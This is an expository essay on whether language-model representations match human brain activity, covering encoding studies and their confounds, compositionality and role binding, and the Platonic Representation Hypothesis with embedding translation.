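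Recordings from the frontal and temporal language areas give a different picture of how the code is organised. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes eight patients who held conversations with microelectrode arrays in place. The team recorded 579 neurons and nearly 2,000 spoken sentences, according to *How does the brain build sentences?* (Ji, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work. About 9% of the neurons responded to parts of speech, while others followed a word's grammatical links or its depth in the sentence structure. Most of the cells that carried such information handled either grammar or meaning, and very few handled both. As a group, they reflected up to five preceding words.

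This specialisation is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons, like the units of a language model, respond to mixtures of many features. It is less of a problem for the idea that brains and models share a geometry, because geometry does not depend on the choice of axes. A brain with specialised neurons and a model with mixed units could still arrange sentences in the same way. But the specialisation would mean that grammar and meaning lie along largely separate directions in the brain, and researchers could check whether the same is true in the model.

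### Beyond the language network

A theory of meaning must cover more than the brain areas that respond to sentences. Ryskina and colleagues used their 180 concepts to look for areas that respond to a concept however it is presented. For each voxel, they correlated its responses to the concepts between each pair of formats (sentences, word clouds and pictures) and averaged the three correlations. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats gets a high consistency score.

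Consistent voxels clustered in the left temporal lobe, the left inferior frontal lobe and an area involved in vision on the underside of the left hemisphere. Language models predicted activity better where consistency was higher, even in places that respond only weakly to sentences. This suggests that the models' vectors capture something about concepts as well as wording.

However, the concept's name appeared in bold type in all three formats, including beside the pictures, and participants had to think about what the word meant. An area that only recognised printed words could therefore look consistent across formats. An experiment with unlabelled pictures would better test whether these areas represent concepts.

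Comparisons made during conversation found matches in further brain areas. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino analysed scans of seven Japanese speakers who chatted with someone outside the scanner. Three language models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, predicted brain activity during both speaking and listening. Predictions from the middle layers were the most accurate, and accuracy rose as the researchers gave the models more of the preceding conversation, up to 32 seconds.

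The models predicted activity well in the auditory cortex during listening and in areas that control movement during speaking, even though they had received only transcripts. Their vectors probably contain information that correlates with sound and movement, as Paris and Finn found with loudness, so a high score in these areas is weak evidence that models and brains share a code for meaning.

The borders of the language network are uncertain. Trafton (2026), in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, reports that MIT researchers used scans of more than 700 people to identify 17 more regions involved in understanding language. A match between a language model and brain activity outside the classic language areas may therefore still reflect language processing.

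### Language and reasoning

People can lose much of their language and keep other abilities. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men struggled with sentences such as "the man killed the lion", in which only the word order shows who did what. But they could do subtraction, where order also matters, and work out sums with brackets.

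Brain scans of healthy people support the same division. Many kinds of demanding tasks, such as arithmetic and holding things in memory, engage a set of areas called the multiple-demand network. Blank, Kanwisher and Fedorenko reported in 2014 that activity in this network fluctuates separately from activity in the language network. The two networks may also age differently. *Language skills stay strong in older adults* (Trafton, 2026) describes an MIT study in which the language network's activity during language tasks was nearly identical in older and younger adults, although other cognitive abilities decline with age. This result is weaker evidence, because two abilities could decline at different rates even if they shared some brain mechanisms.

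If a person can lose an area of the language network and still do arithmetic, then GPT-2's success at predicting activity in that area is evidence about how the brain encodes language, but little evidence about how the person does arithmetic. Language and reasoning can still interact, since people reason about what they hear and often talk themselves through a problem.

A language model uses one series of vectors both to parse a sentence and to solve a problem stated in it, whereas a brain appears to use different networks for much of this work. The two could still be alike at a finer level if the model represents language and reasoning in separate directions of its latent space. To find out, researchers could remove the directions that matter most for grammar and test whether the model can still subtract, as Varley's patients could.

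The general-principle claim could still hold despite the separation, because the multiple-demand network might have its own latent space. The experiment with stretching birds suggests that the brain can organise at least some non-verbal material this way. But cognition would then involve several spaces with different contents and perhaps different rules, and a language model's space would be a guide to one or two of them.

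The studies of language models described here cannot settle this, because their participants listened, read, talked or thought about concepts, and none had to solve a hard problem. A direct test would give people and a language model the same puzzles, preferably ones with few words. It would then compare how well the model's activations predict activity in the multiple-demand network during the puzzles with how well they predict activity in the language network when the same people listen to a story.

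## What can produce a match without a shared code

A language model's vectors reflect more than meaning. They also reflect features such as a word's position in its sentence and the sentence's length, and a regression can use any of these to predict brain activity. The second test for a foundational concept is how much of the match remains after researchers control for such features.

To test a simple explanation, researchers usually predict brain activity from simple features alone, then from those features and the language model together, and calculate how much the model adds. Suppose the model alone explains 5% of the variance in a voxel, sentence length alone explains 4%, and the two together explain 5.5%. The model adds 1.5 points, which is 30% of what it explains alone, so sentence length accounts for the other 70%. This method can understate the model's contribution. If longer sentences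 also have richer meanings, the voxel may be responding to meaning, but the calculation attributes the overlap to length.

### Neighbouring moments

Much of the debate concerns a 2021 paper in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance up to the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings better, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

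These scores came from shuffled splits, which put sentences from the same passage into both the fitting and the test data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that does well on such splits but contains no language. It gives each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of its neighbours in the same passage and unrelated to those in other passages. In a larger re-analysis of the same recordings, Hadidi and colleagues found that this baseline roughly matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained when people read short passages, over 50% when they read isolated sentences, and nearly all of it when they listened to stories.

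When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline's score dropped to zero, because it has no information about new material. GPT-2 XL's score also dropped, but stayed significantly above the baseline's. Among models that use context, the better next-word predictors no longer had significantly higher brain scores in any of the three datasets.

Samuel Nastase, whose argument for a shared population code appears earlier, reviewed a preprint of this work in *Open reviews* (2025). He called it "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors, but worried that readers would dismiss sound studies along with the flawed ones. He listed many studies that had split their data properly, including Hong's study of model size and Goldstein's test on new words. He also noted that Caucheteux and King had found the link with next-word prediction in about 100 people, whereas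 the three disputed datasets have ten, five and five participants. The published re-analysis limits its conclusions to those datasets and describes other evidence as mixed but leaning positive. Shuffled splits therefore undermine the 2021 results, but they cannot explain the matches in the podcast recordings.

Even a real match may have little to do with next-word prediction. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* used two fMRI datasets to identify which words mattered most for predicting the next word and which mattered most for predicting brain activity, and the two sets were largely different. Next-word prediction relied on syntax and on the earliest and latest words, while predicting brain activity relied more on meaning and the wider discourse.

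### Position, length and word rate

Holding out whole passages does not remove features that recur in every passage. Brain activity may climb at the start of a story or build up over a sentence, and a language model's vectors also encode position. Feghhi and colleagues tested this on the short passages, adding features from simplest to most complex. The table gives the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the features accounted for at each step.

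| Features included | First experiment (9 people) | Second experiment (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Also one fixed vector per word | 81% | 90% |
| Also the sense of each word | 86% | 93% |
| Also grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Features that don't depend on context, plus information about what pronouns refer to, could account for most of what GPT-2 XL explained, which was only 3–4% of the variance. Hadidi and colleagues found similar results in all three datasets and with three other language models. After they included position, word rate and, for the passages, GloVe vectors, adding GPT-2 XL significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels for the passages and 4.7% of electrodes for the isolated sentences.

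Position may itself be a stand-in for comprehension. While people read the isolated sentences, many electrodes recorded more activity with each word, apparently as the meaning of the sentence built up. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they cannot separate position from comprehension. Nastase also objected that the analysis covered only areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. If those areas are equally active for every sentence, there are few differences for a language model to predict.

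*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied far stricter controls to newer recordings, including the podcast data. A model's vectors had to predict brain activity better than both simple features and the best of several decoys, such as the same vectors shifted in time or random vectors with the same number of dimensions. The model's vectors then had to pass three further tests, and none of the 146 comparisons met every requirement.

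I would not read much into this failure. Only 35 of Jia's 414 prediction scores were above zero even before any controls, whereas Paris and Finn found that a middle layer of Llama 3 significantly predicted 602 of the podcast's 1,330 electrodes. Jia's analysis seems to have missed a match that others find easily in the same recordings. It also failed a check on the podcast data that replaced the model's activity with one listener's brain activity and tried to match it to another listener's. An analysis that cannot match two people to each other is a poor test of whether a language model matches either of them. The same check succeeded on repeated recordings of people watching films, so the negative result from those recordings is stronger evidence.

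### Word meaning without context

If a brain area responds to "fox" in the same way in every sentence, fixed word vectors could predict its activity well. A language model could too, because its vectors keep much of the original word's meaning from layer to layer.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and held out each of the nine scanning runs in turn. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, did as well as or better than multilingual BERT in all three languages. Most pairs of BERT layers had statistically indistinguishable scores in most regions, even though the vectors changed steadily from layer to layer. The researchers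 also did not find the pattern expected if the model's layers corresponded to stages in the brain, with early layers best matching sensory areas and later layers best matching areas further along in processing.

FastText and BERT differ in training and size as well as in their use of context. For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues used the English data to compare the vectors that enter BERT's first layer with those that leave its last. The last layer explained variance that the input vectors did not in 46 regions, about a ninth of the total, and the reverse was not true in any region. Context therefore improved the match in those 46 regions, although they were not concentrated in areas known for handling context.

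The experiment probably understates the role of context. BERT received only the current sentence, 15 words on average, which is a few seconds of speech. In the study of Japanese conversations, scores kept rising as the models received up to 32 seconds. Yang and colleagues also suggest that a children's story with simple grammar may need little context, and that fMRI may be too slow to detect rapid changes in meaning. Electrodes gave a better result for GPT-2, whose vectors were the only ones to capture differences between a new word and its closest match. And Hadidi and colleagues, for all their criticism, found that fixed word vectors scored below every contextual model in all three of their datasets. Word meaning alone seems to explain most of a typical fMRI score, but not the whole match. (Whether the scores depend on word order is a question for the next section.)

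### The sound of speech

When people listen to a story, part of their brain activity follows the sound. Models that take audio as input can match that part without representing what anyone is saying. Mesgarani (2026) tested three such models, Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, on electrode recordings of people listening to a podcast. The researchers compared the models with six sets of simpler features, ranging from the sound spectrum and the presence of speech to phonetics, syntax and word meaning.

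These lower-level speech features accounted for most of the match. They could not explain some of the information about meaning, and this unexplained part increased with model size and context length. Across successive layers, the models' representations lost acoustic detail and gained information about meaning.

A text model can benefit from sound only indirectly, as in Paris and Finn's result on loudness. Controls for sound are therefore most important in the auditory cortex, where text models often score highly. Many fMRI studies already include such controls, and Nastase notes that researchers have included word rate and speech sounds in their regressions since at least 2016.

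### Networks that have learned nothing

Schrimpf's team also found that language models with random, untrained parameters predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the architecture itself makes a model's computations more like the brain's.

Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position together accounted for 98% of an untrained GPT-2 XL's match to brain responses in one experiment and 100% in the other. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar position vectors, even if those vectors are random. The network's output also reflects sentence length, because one of its first steps makes its numbers slightly positive on average, and longer sentences therefore have larger totals when researchers add up the vectors of their tokens. Hadidi and colleagues later found that length and position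 accounted for over 98% of the match in all three datasets, and that the untrained network added nothing significant in any voxel, electrode or region.

How much training adds depends on the recording. Paris and Finn counted the sites that the middle layer of the smaller GPT-2 significantly predicted. In the podcast recordings, an untrained version predicted 128 electrodes and the trained one 467. In fMRI scans of people listening to stories, the untrained version predicted about 307,000 voxels and the trained one about 335,000. GloVe, which does encode word meanings, predicted only 229,000. These counts don't measure how well the models predicted each site, but they show that a significant fMRI score alone is hardly evidence that a model has learned anything.

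A better measure is how much a model gains from learning a language. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. The last three contained the same programs in different forms. If brain scores came from abstract structure that language and programs share, models trained on more abstract code should score higher, with Python first, then C, assembly and machine code. The scores below are averages over all 12 layers.

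| Brain recordings | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 separate sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Sentences read word by word (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English clearly beat models trained on code on the first two datasets, but there was no significant difference on the others. Models trained on code did about as well as untrained ones, and no layer showed the full predicted order. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't need a regression, supports the result for the short passages. Distances between sentences in the English models correlated with those in the brain at up to 0.14, while the correlation for the other models was no higher than 0.07.

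This is good evidence that part of the match comes from learning a human language. But the untrained networks already reached about half of the English models' score on the passages and over four fifths on the separate sentences. Much of the gain from training may also come from function words and common sentence patterns rather than word meanings, which would make it weaker evidence of a shared code for meaning. Parra retrained some models on the same English stories after replacing every content word, such as a noun or verb, with an invented one. These models scored 0.115 on the passages, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original stories. All of these models were small and had little training, and larger ones may gain more from word meanings.

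### Twenty dimensions out of thousands

The finding by Paris and Finn that 1–3% of an embedding's dimensions are enough for the full brain score may be the hardest to interpret. They analysed the podcast recordings, electrode recordings of three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI scans of eight people listening to stories. They used a method called reduced-rank regression:

1. They fitted an ordinary encoding model from all the embedding's dimensions to all the recording sites at once.
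2. They found the main patterns in its predictions. If many electrodes rise and fall together, one pattern covers them all.
3. They identified the directions in the embedding that produce the strongest patterns, and discarded everything else.
4. They fitted a new encoding model on those directions alone and tested it on new material.
5. They repeated this with more and more directions until the scores reached 99% of their maximum, at poorly predicted sites as well as well-predicted ones.

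This method gave about 20 directions for the podcast, compared with hundreds of principal components. The smaller encoding models often did better than the full ones.

The evidence for a compact shared space is that the directions carry over from one person to another. Paris and Finn learned them from all participants but one, then fitted a new regression for the person left out. In the podcast and fMRI data, they needed about as many directions as when they had included that person's data in learning them. The directions also carried over between datasets, though less well, so they are not quirks of individual brains. Parra's earlier paper also found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist when the embeddings have fewer dimensions, so the match is not simply a result of fitting the regression with thousands of predictors.

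Three details count against reading the result as the discovery of a shared code. First, the low number also holds for an untrained GPT-2, so it isn't evidence of anything the models learned. Second, the selected directions are rich in the kind of information that, according to the control studies, could produce a match without a shared code. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to recover from these directions than from the same number of principal components. Third, the directions depend on the instrument. The features that stood out in the two electrode datasets were similar (a correlation of 0.70) but had almost no relation to those in the fMRI data (−0.11 and −0.12). How concrete a word is, for example, stood out only with fMRI.

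If the number is low only because the recordings are noisy, it should rise with cleaner or longer recordings. If it stayed near 20 even then, that would suggest that the language model and the brain share only a small part of their spaces.

A few dozen dimensions can predict brain activity fairly well even when they are not a language model's own axes. *SCRIBE* (2026) predicts fMRI activity from semantic features that people can interpret, and cutting these from 65 to 33 did not reduce its score. On balance, the low-dimensional result weakens the shared-code claim. It is compatible with people and language models sharing a small set of distinctions, but most of the model's geometry has no demonstrated counterpart in the recordings.

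### Heads that resemble the brain and heads that solve the task

A match can hold up under every control on the data and still involve parts of the model that contribute little to its output. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this with puzzles that need almost no language. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B, while the researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. Seventeen language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, solved versions made of words or symbols.

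The team gave each attention head two scores. The first, the brain score, used RSA to compare how the head and frontal EEG distinguished eight kinds of pattern. The second measured how much the head contributed to the answer. To calculate it, they scrambled a puzzle, inserted the head's output from intact puzzles, and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017.

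Removing heads gave a similar result. When the team removed the 12.5% of heads that contributed most to the answer, accuracy fell by 42.6 percentage points more than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the heads most like the brain lowered accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than random removal, and reaching that loss meant removing 24.5% of all heads. One group of heads attended mainly to the odd symbol out, where people also tended to look, but these heads contributed little to solving the puzzle. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 of them lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

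Removing the brain-like heads still did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. Pinier and colleagues also cite two studies that suggest a closer link between resemblance to the brain and function. In one, training language models to predict brain activity badly also made them worse at language tasks. In the other, units chosen for responding to language were both important to the model and more brain-like than random units. Pinier and colleagues think these findings don't necessarily conflict with their own, because the studies chose and altered parts of the models in different ways. Their own brain scores also rest on only 28 pairs of patterns and one average EEG signal, which may reflect how people looked at the icons more than how they worked out the answer. Different heads might appear brain-like if the recording better isolated the reasoning.

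## Whether points in a space can carry sentence structure

Word meanings account for much of the measured match between brains and language models, but the third test concerns how words combine. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Linguists use the term compositionality to mean that a sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they are combined. A latent space that could not distinguish these two sentences would be a poor basis for a theory of thought, even if it separated animals from vehicles well.

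### The argument of 1988

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn directed their argument at connectionist networks, the ancestors of language models. They began from an idea that is still common. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, describes concepts as recombinable elements of thought, so that someone who thinks "birds fly" uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

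1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. Systematicity needs an explanation, because a mind could lack it. A tourist with a memorised phrasebook may be able to say one sentence and have no idea how to say its reverse.
3. Symbols explain it. If the thought has the form *x* loves *y*, with John and Mary in the two places, a mind that can build one thought has everything it needs to build the other.
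4. Nothing about a network guarantees this. An engineer could build one with a pattern of activity for "John loves Mary" and none for the reverse.
5. An engineer could also build a network whose patterns behave like symbols. But then the symbols explain the thinking, and the network is only the hardware.

The argument is hard to refute because, under its fifth step, any successful network is evidence for symbols. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, still defend a symbolic language of thought, but they accept that minds may also use images, associations and something like deep neural networks.

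### Binding words to roles

Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 2) and the vector for "man" is (3, 1). The simplest way to combine words is to add their vectors. If we ignore the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both add up to (4, 3), so the sum doesn't show who bites whom.

Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product. Each role also gets a vector, say (1, 0) for the agent, who acts, and (0, 1) for the patient, who is acted on. To bind a word to a role, one multiplies every number of the word by every number of the role. Dog as agent becomes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and man as patient becomes one with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the matrices gives each sentence its own result:

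| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

Multiplying the matrix by the agent vector identifies who did the biting. For the first sentence, the result is (1, 2), the vector for dog. The four entries of each matrix can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, so a point can carry sentence structure. The two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.67 in this space, compared with 1 when their word vectors are added.

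In this example the agent has a column to itself, which looks much like a slot for a symbol. But the agent role could instead be (1, 1) and the other role (1, −1). "Dog bites man" then has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and all four numbers depend on both words. Multiplying by the agent vector and halving the result still gives the vector for "dog". The dispute over whether such a code contains symbols is partly about what to call a symbol, since both sides can agree on what the network does.

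The practical drawback is the size of the vectors. With word vectors of 4,096 numbers and eight roles, a simple sentence needs 32,768 numbers. If another sentence fills one of its roles, as in "Mary thinks the dog bit the man", it needs 262,144. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by multiplying two vectors number by number, which leaves the length unchanged.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, illustrate the method with the birthplaces of American presidents. Multiplying the vector for Virginia by the vector for George Washington stores the fact that Washington was born there. A second fact can be stored by adding the product of Texas and Lyndon Johnson to the same vector. Dividing the sum by Johnson's vector gives Texas plus some noise. If the vectors consist of 4,096 random values of 1 and −1, the result has a cosine of about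 0.71 with Texas. With ten stored facts, the cosine would be about 0.32, still far above the roughly 0.016 typical of unrelated vectors.

### The case that concepts are vectors

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can support everything people do with concepts, while earlier theories explained only part of it. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a goose, which fits a theory based on distance. But people also give definitions, reason about causes, and make up categories when they need them, such as things to take from home in a fire. These abilities seem to require something more like rules and symbols.

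On their account, a vector gets its meaning from its part in a computation. They compare this to how a computer can represent fractions as pairs of whole numbers. If it adds (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) by the rule (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*), then (1, 2) plus (1, 3) is (5, 6), and the pairs behave like ½, ⅓ and ⅚. The pair (1, 2) represents a half only because of how the rules use it. In the same way, a vector could stand for an agent or a cause because of how the rest of the system uses it.

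This is a good answer to the objection that vectors cannot carry structure. It is much weaker evidence about what brains do, because a format that can simulate any computation is compatible with almost any theory of the mind, including a symbolic one. Piantadosi and colleagues present their view as a way to unify symbolic theories with others.

They also acknowledge that the two abilities they want to combine conflict. Vector symbolic architectures often use random vectors to keep stored facts apart, but in a space of meanings, similar concepts such as dog and wolf have to be close together. They suggest that each task may use its own projection of a shared vector, and leave the details to future work.

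### How regular language is

Nastase and colleagues instead question the first step of the 1988 argument, arguing that real language is less regular than algebra. Research on comprehension partly supports this. According to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024), people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" typically understand that the daughter got the candle. Readers also often miss the error in "You that read wrong again!" The brain's language network responds as strongly to sentences with rearranged words as to normal ones, as long as nearby words still tend to go together.

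Plausibility can override word order when a sentence is odd enough to look like a mistake, but readers still need word order to understand surprising news, such as a man biting a dog. The reply from Nastase and colleagues therefore implies that systematicity is a matter of degree, but much of it still needs to be explained.

It also makes brain scores harder to interpret. In ordinary stories, different meanings usually come with different words, so a model can predict brain activity well while representing almost nothing about who did what to whom. Studies that shuffled the words in a model's input found only modest drops in its brain scores. *Beyond next-word prediction* (2026) reports that hierarchical composition, building phrases out of smaller phrases, does affect how well language models align with brain activity over time. A more direct test is to keep the words nearly the same and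 change their roles.

### Swapping the cameraman and the director

James Fodor (not the Jerry Fodor of 1988), Murawski and Suzuki ran such a test in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026). They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants replace a word, such as "brought" with "sold", or add details that hardly change the event. Others rearrange the nouns, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

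Thirty people read every sentence, usually four times, in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner. The team used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain activity with various models, controlling for differences in sentence length. Of the 5,778 sentence pairs, the 918 from within a set mattered most, because those sentences share many words.

The team compared four main approaches:

- Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order.
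- Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The score is the average for five of them, including an embedding model from OpenAI.
- A graph that links the concepts in a sentence by their relations.
- A hybrid, in which GPT-4 labels the words with roles such as agent and patient, and each role gets its own word vector. Two sentences are similar if the same roles have similar contents.

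About 500 other people rated the similarity of the sentences online. The table gives the correlations for pairs from within a set.

| Model | With brain activity in the language network | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative values are partly a result of the design. Swapping two nouns in a sentence changes the event it describes without changing its words, whereas added details bring in new words but leave the event mostly the same. A model that compares only words will therefore tend to rank the pairs in the opposite order from a brain that tracks the event. The transformers did significantly better than averaged words and significantly worse than the hybrid, as the team had predicted in a preregistered plan.

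When the team included all 5,778 pairs, the transformers and the averaged word vectors scored almost the same. One would expect this if scores on ordinary test material depend mostly on knowledge of words.

The hybrid's success supports role binding, particularly Smolensky's version. If role vectors are perpendicular, comparing two tensor products amounts to comparing agent with agent and patient with patient, which is essentially what the hybrid does. In *Human brains track who did what to whom*, Dolan (2026) mentions a 2015 brain-imaging study that fits this idea. It found that neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately track who performs an action and whom it is done to.

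### The reviewers' reservations

The editors of the journal *eLife* called the evidence solid in their published assessment of an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. The reviewers had several more specific concerns.

The most serious problem is that the human ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity for pairs within a set. This makes it hard to be sure that the brain data reflect meaning. Fodor and colleagues reply that the raters compared sentences side by side, while a different group read one sentence at a time in the scanner. This difference may explain the result, but that has not been tested.

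Another concern is that the graph model may have picked up how the sentences looked on the screen, since it matched the visual cortex better than it matched the language areas. The team repeated the analysis, controlling for similarity in the visual cortex. The four models kept the same pattern, and the transformers' scores dropped far more than the hybrid's.

The results also depend on how one measures similarity, because a second way of comparing the same graphs gave much lower correlations with the brain. On the full set of pairs, an early layer of Llama 3 correlated more strongly with the brain than any other model did, but this was no longer true after the control for vision.

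Another problem is how the team turned a sentence into one vector. For several models, including Llama 3, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, which can erase roles. Suppose a model marks roles by appending two numbers to each word's vector, (1, 0) for an agent and (0, 1) for a patient. Dog as agent is then (1, 2, 1, 0) and man as patient is (3, 1, 0, 1), and they add up to (4, 3, 1, 1). Man as agent and dog as patient add up to the same vector, so the average doesn't show which is the agent, even though the individual word vectors do. Real models mix information in more complicated ways, so an average probably keeps some trace of the roles, but the experiment may understate what the models represent.

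### Which objection still stands

Vectors can carry sentence structure, as the tensor product proves. Language models also handle role reversals in practice. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences within each set, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than those of any model in the table. The hybrid relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. Fodor and colleagues state that their results do not show a failure to represent roles.

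Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation is harder to dismiss. A language model learns to be systematic from text in which most names appear both before and after verbs like "loves". Its architecture does not guarantee this, but symbols don't either, since a programmer could write a rule that accepts "John" only in first place. It is also unclear whether the learned solution amounts to symbols. Piantadosi and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks trained to predict text may develop something like tensor products. If so, the fifth step of the 1988 argument would apply to them.

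The strongest objection to current models is that they can place two sentences close together because the sentences share words, even when the models can work out who did what to whom. In a study of four language models that used no brain data, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that swapping agent and patient affected the similarity of the models' sentence representations much less than it affected people's judgments, although some attention heads did track the roles.

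This counts against the shared-code claim, which requires the same sentences to be close together in brains and in models. It does not count against latent spaces in general, because the hybrid that best matched the brain is made of vectors. The brain evidence is one fMRI study with small correlations, and its language models were several generations old when the final version appeared in October 2026. A stronger test would use current models, compare the vectors of individual words in their roles, and use finer brain recordings. Ji reports that in the study of 579 neurons described earlier, single cells carried different linguistic information from the combined electrical signal around them. fMRI blends the activity of far more cells than that signal does.

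## Whether capable systems converge on one space

Brains and language models consist of different parts and learn in different ways, so any similarity in how they arrange meanings needs explaining. A popular explanation is that both learn about the same world and that there are few good ways to represent it. If so, models should come to resemble brains more as they improve.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

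*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are like two shadows of one object. If the hypothesis is right, networks that learn enough from either images or text should arrive at the same model of the object.

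They give three reasons to expect this:

- Every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will do for a thousand tasks than for ten.
- If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think that this tendency grows with size.

They also prove convergence for a simplified world. Consider a network that learns to tell observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. At its optimum, the similarity between two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) equals a constant plus

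log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes. They would appear together in 1% if they were unrelated, so if they appear together in 4%, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. If a text uses "red" and "orange" exactly when those colours appear, the words have the same probabilities as the colours, and a network trained on the text learns the same similarities as one trained on the pictures. Similarly, in real data, the layouts derived from which colours often occur together in photographs and from which colour words occur in similar text are both close to the one people perceive.

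The proof requires every observation to identify the underlying event completely, and real observations rarely do. The word "apple" leaves open whether the fruit is red or green, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that two systems with different information can't converge fully. Good performance doesn't guarantee convergence either. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) derives perfect agreement for a simple type of network, but also finds that most of the optimal solutions to its task do not share a representation, so something in the training has to favour the ones that do.

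To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in a language model. They then counted how many of the ten pictures had their captions on the other list. The score is the average count divided by ten. With 1,024 pictures, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

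The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those in vision models, and more detailed captions increased the agreement. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But the agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. That is far above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, so models may be converging partly because people keep building similar ones.

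### Translation without paired examples

If two spaces have the same structure, it should be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. (This prospect also attracts researchers who study whale calls, for which no dictionary exists.) Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, works as follows:

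1. A small network called an adapter converts the first model's embeddings into a common space. A second network, used for both models, processes them there, and another adapter converts the result into the second model's space.
2. Further networks try to distinguish the translations from the second model's real embeddings, and the translator learns to fool them. This gives the translations the right overall distribution, but a passage about football could still land where one about cooking belongs.
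3. Three constraints make such mix-ups less likely. An embedding converted into the common space and back must come out unchanged. So must one translated into the other model's space and back. And passages that were similar before translation must be similar afterwards.

For training, the two models each embedded a million passages, with none in common. The team then translated the first model's embeddings of new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the second model's embedding of the same passage than to its embeddings of 8,191 others.

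The tests covered all 20 translation directions between five models. Six directions provide little evidence, because they connect models that all derive from BERT, and the nearest embedding was nearly always the right match even without translation. In the other 14, the nearest embedding was almost never the right match without translation, but it was right 82% to nearly 100% of the time with translation. The cosine similarity between a translation and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across all 20 directions.

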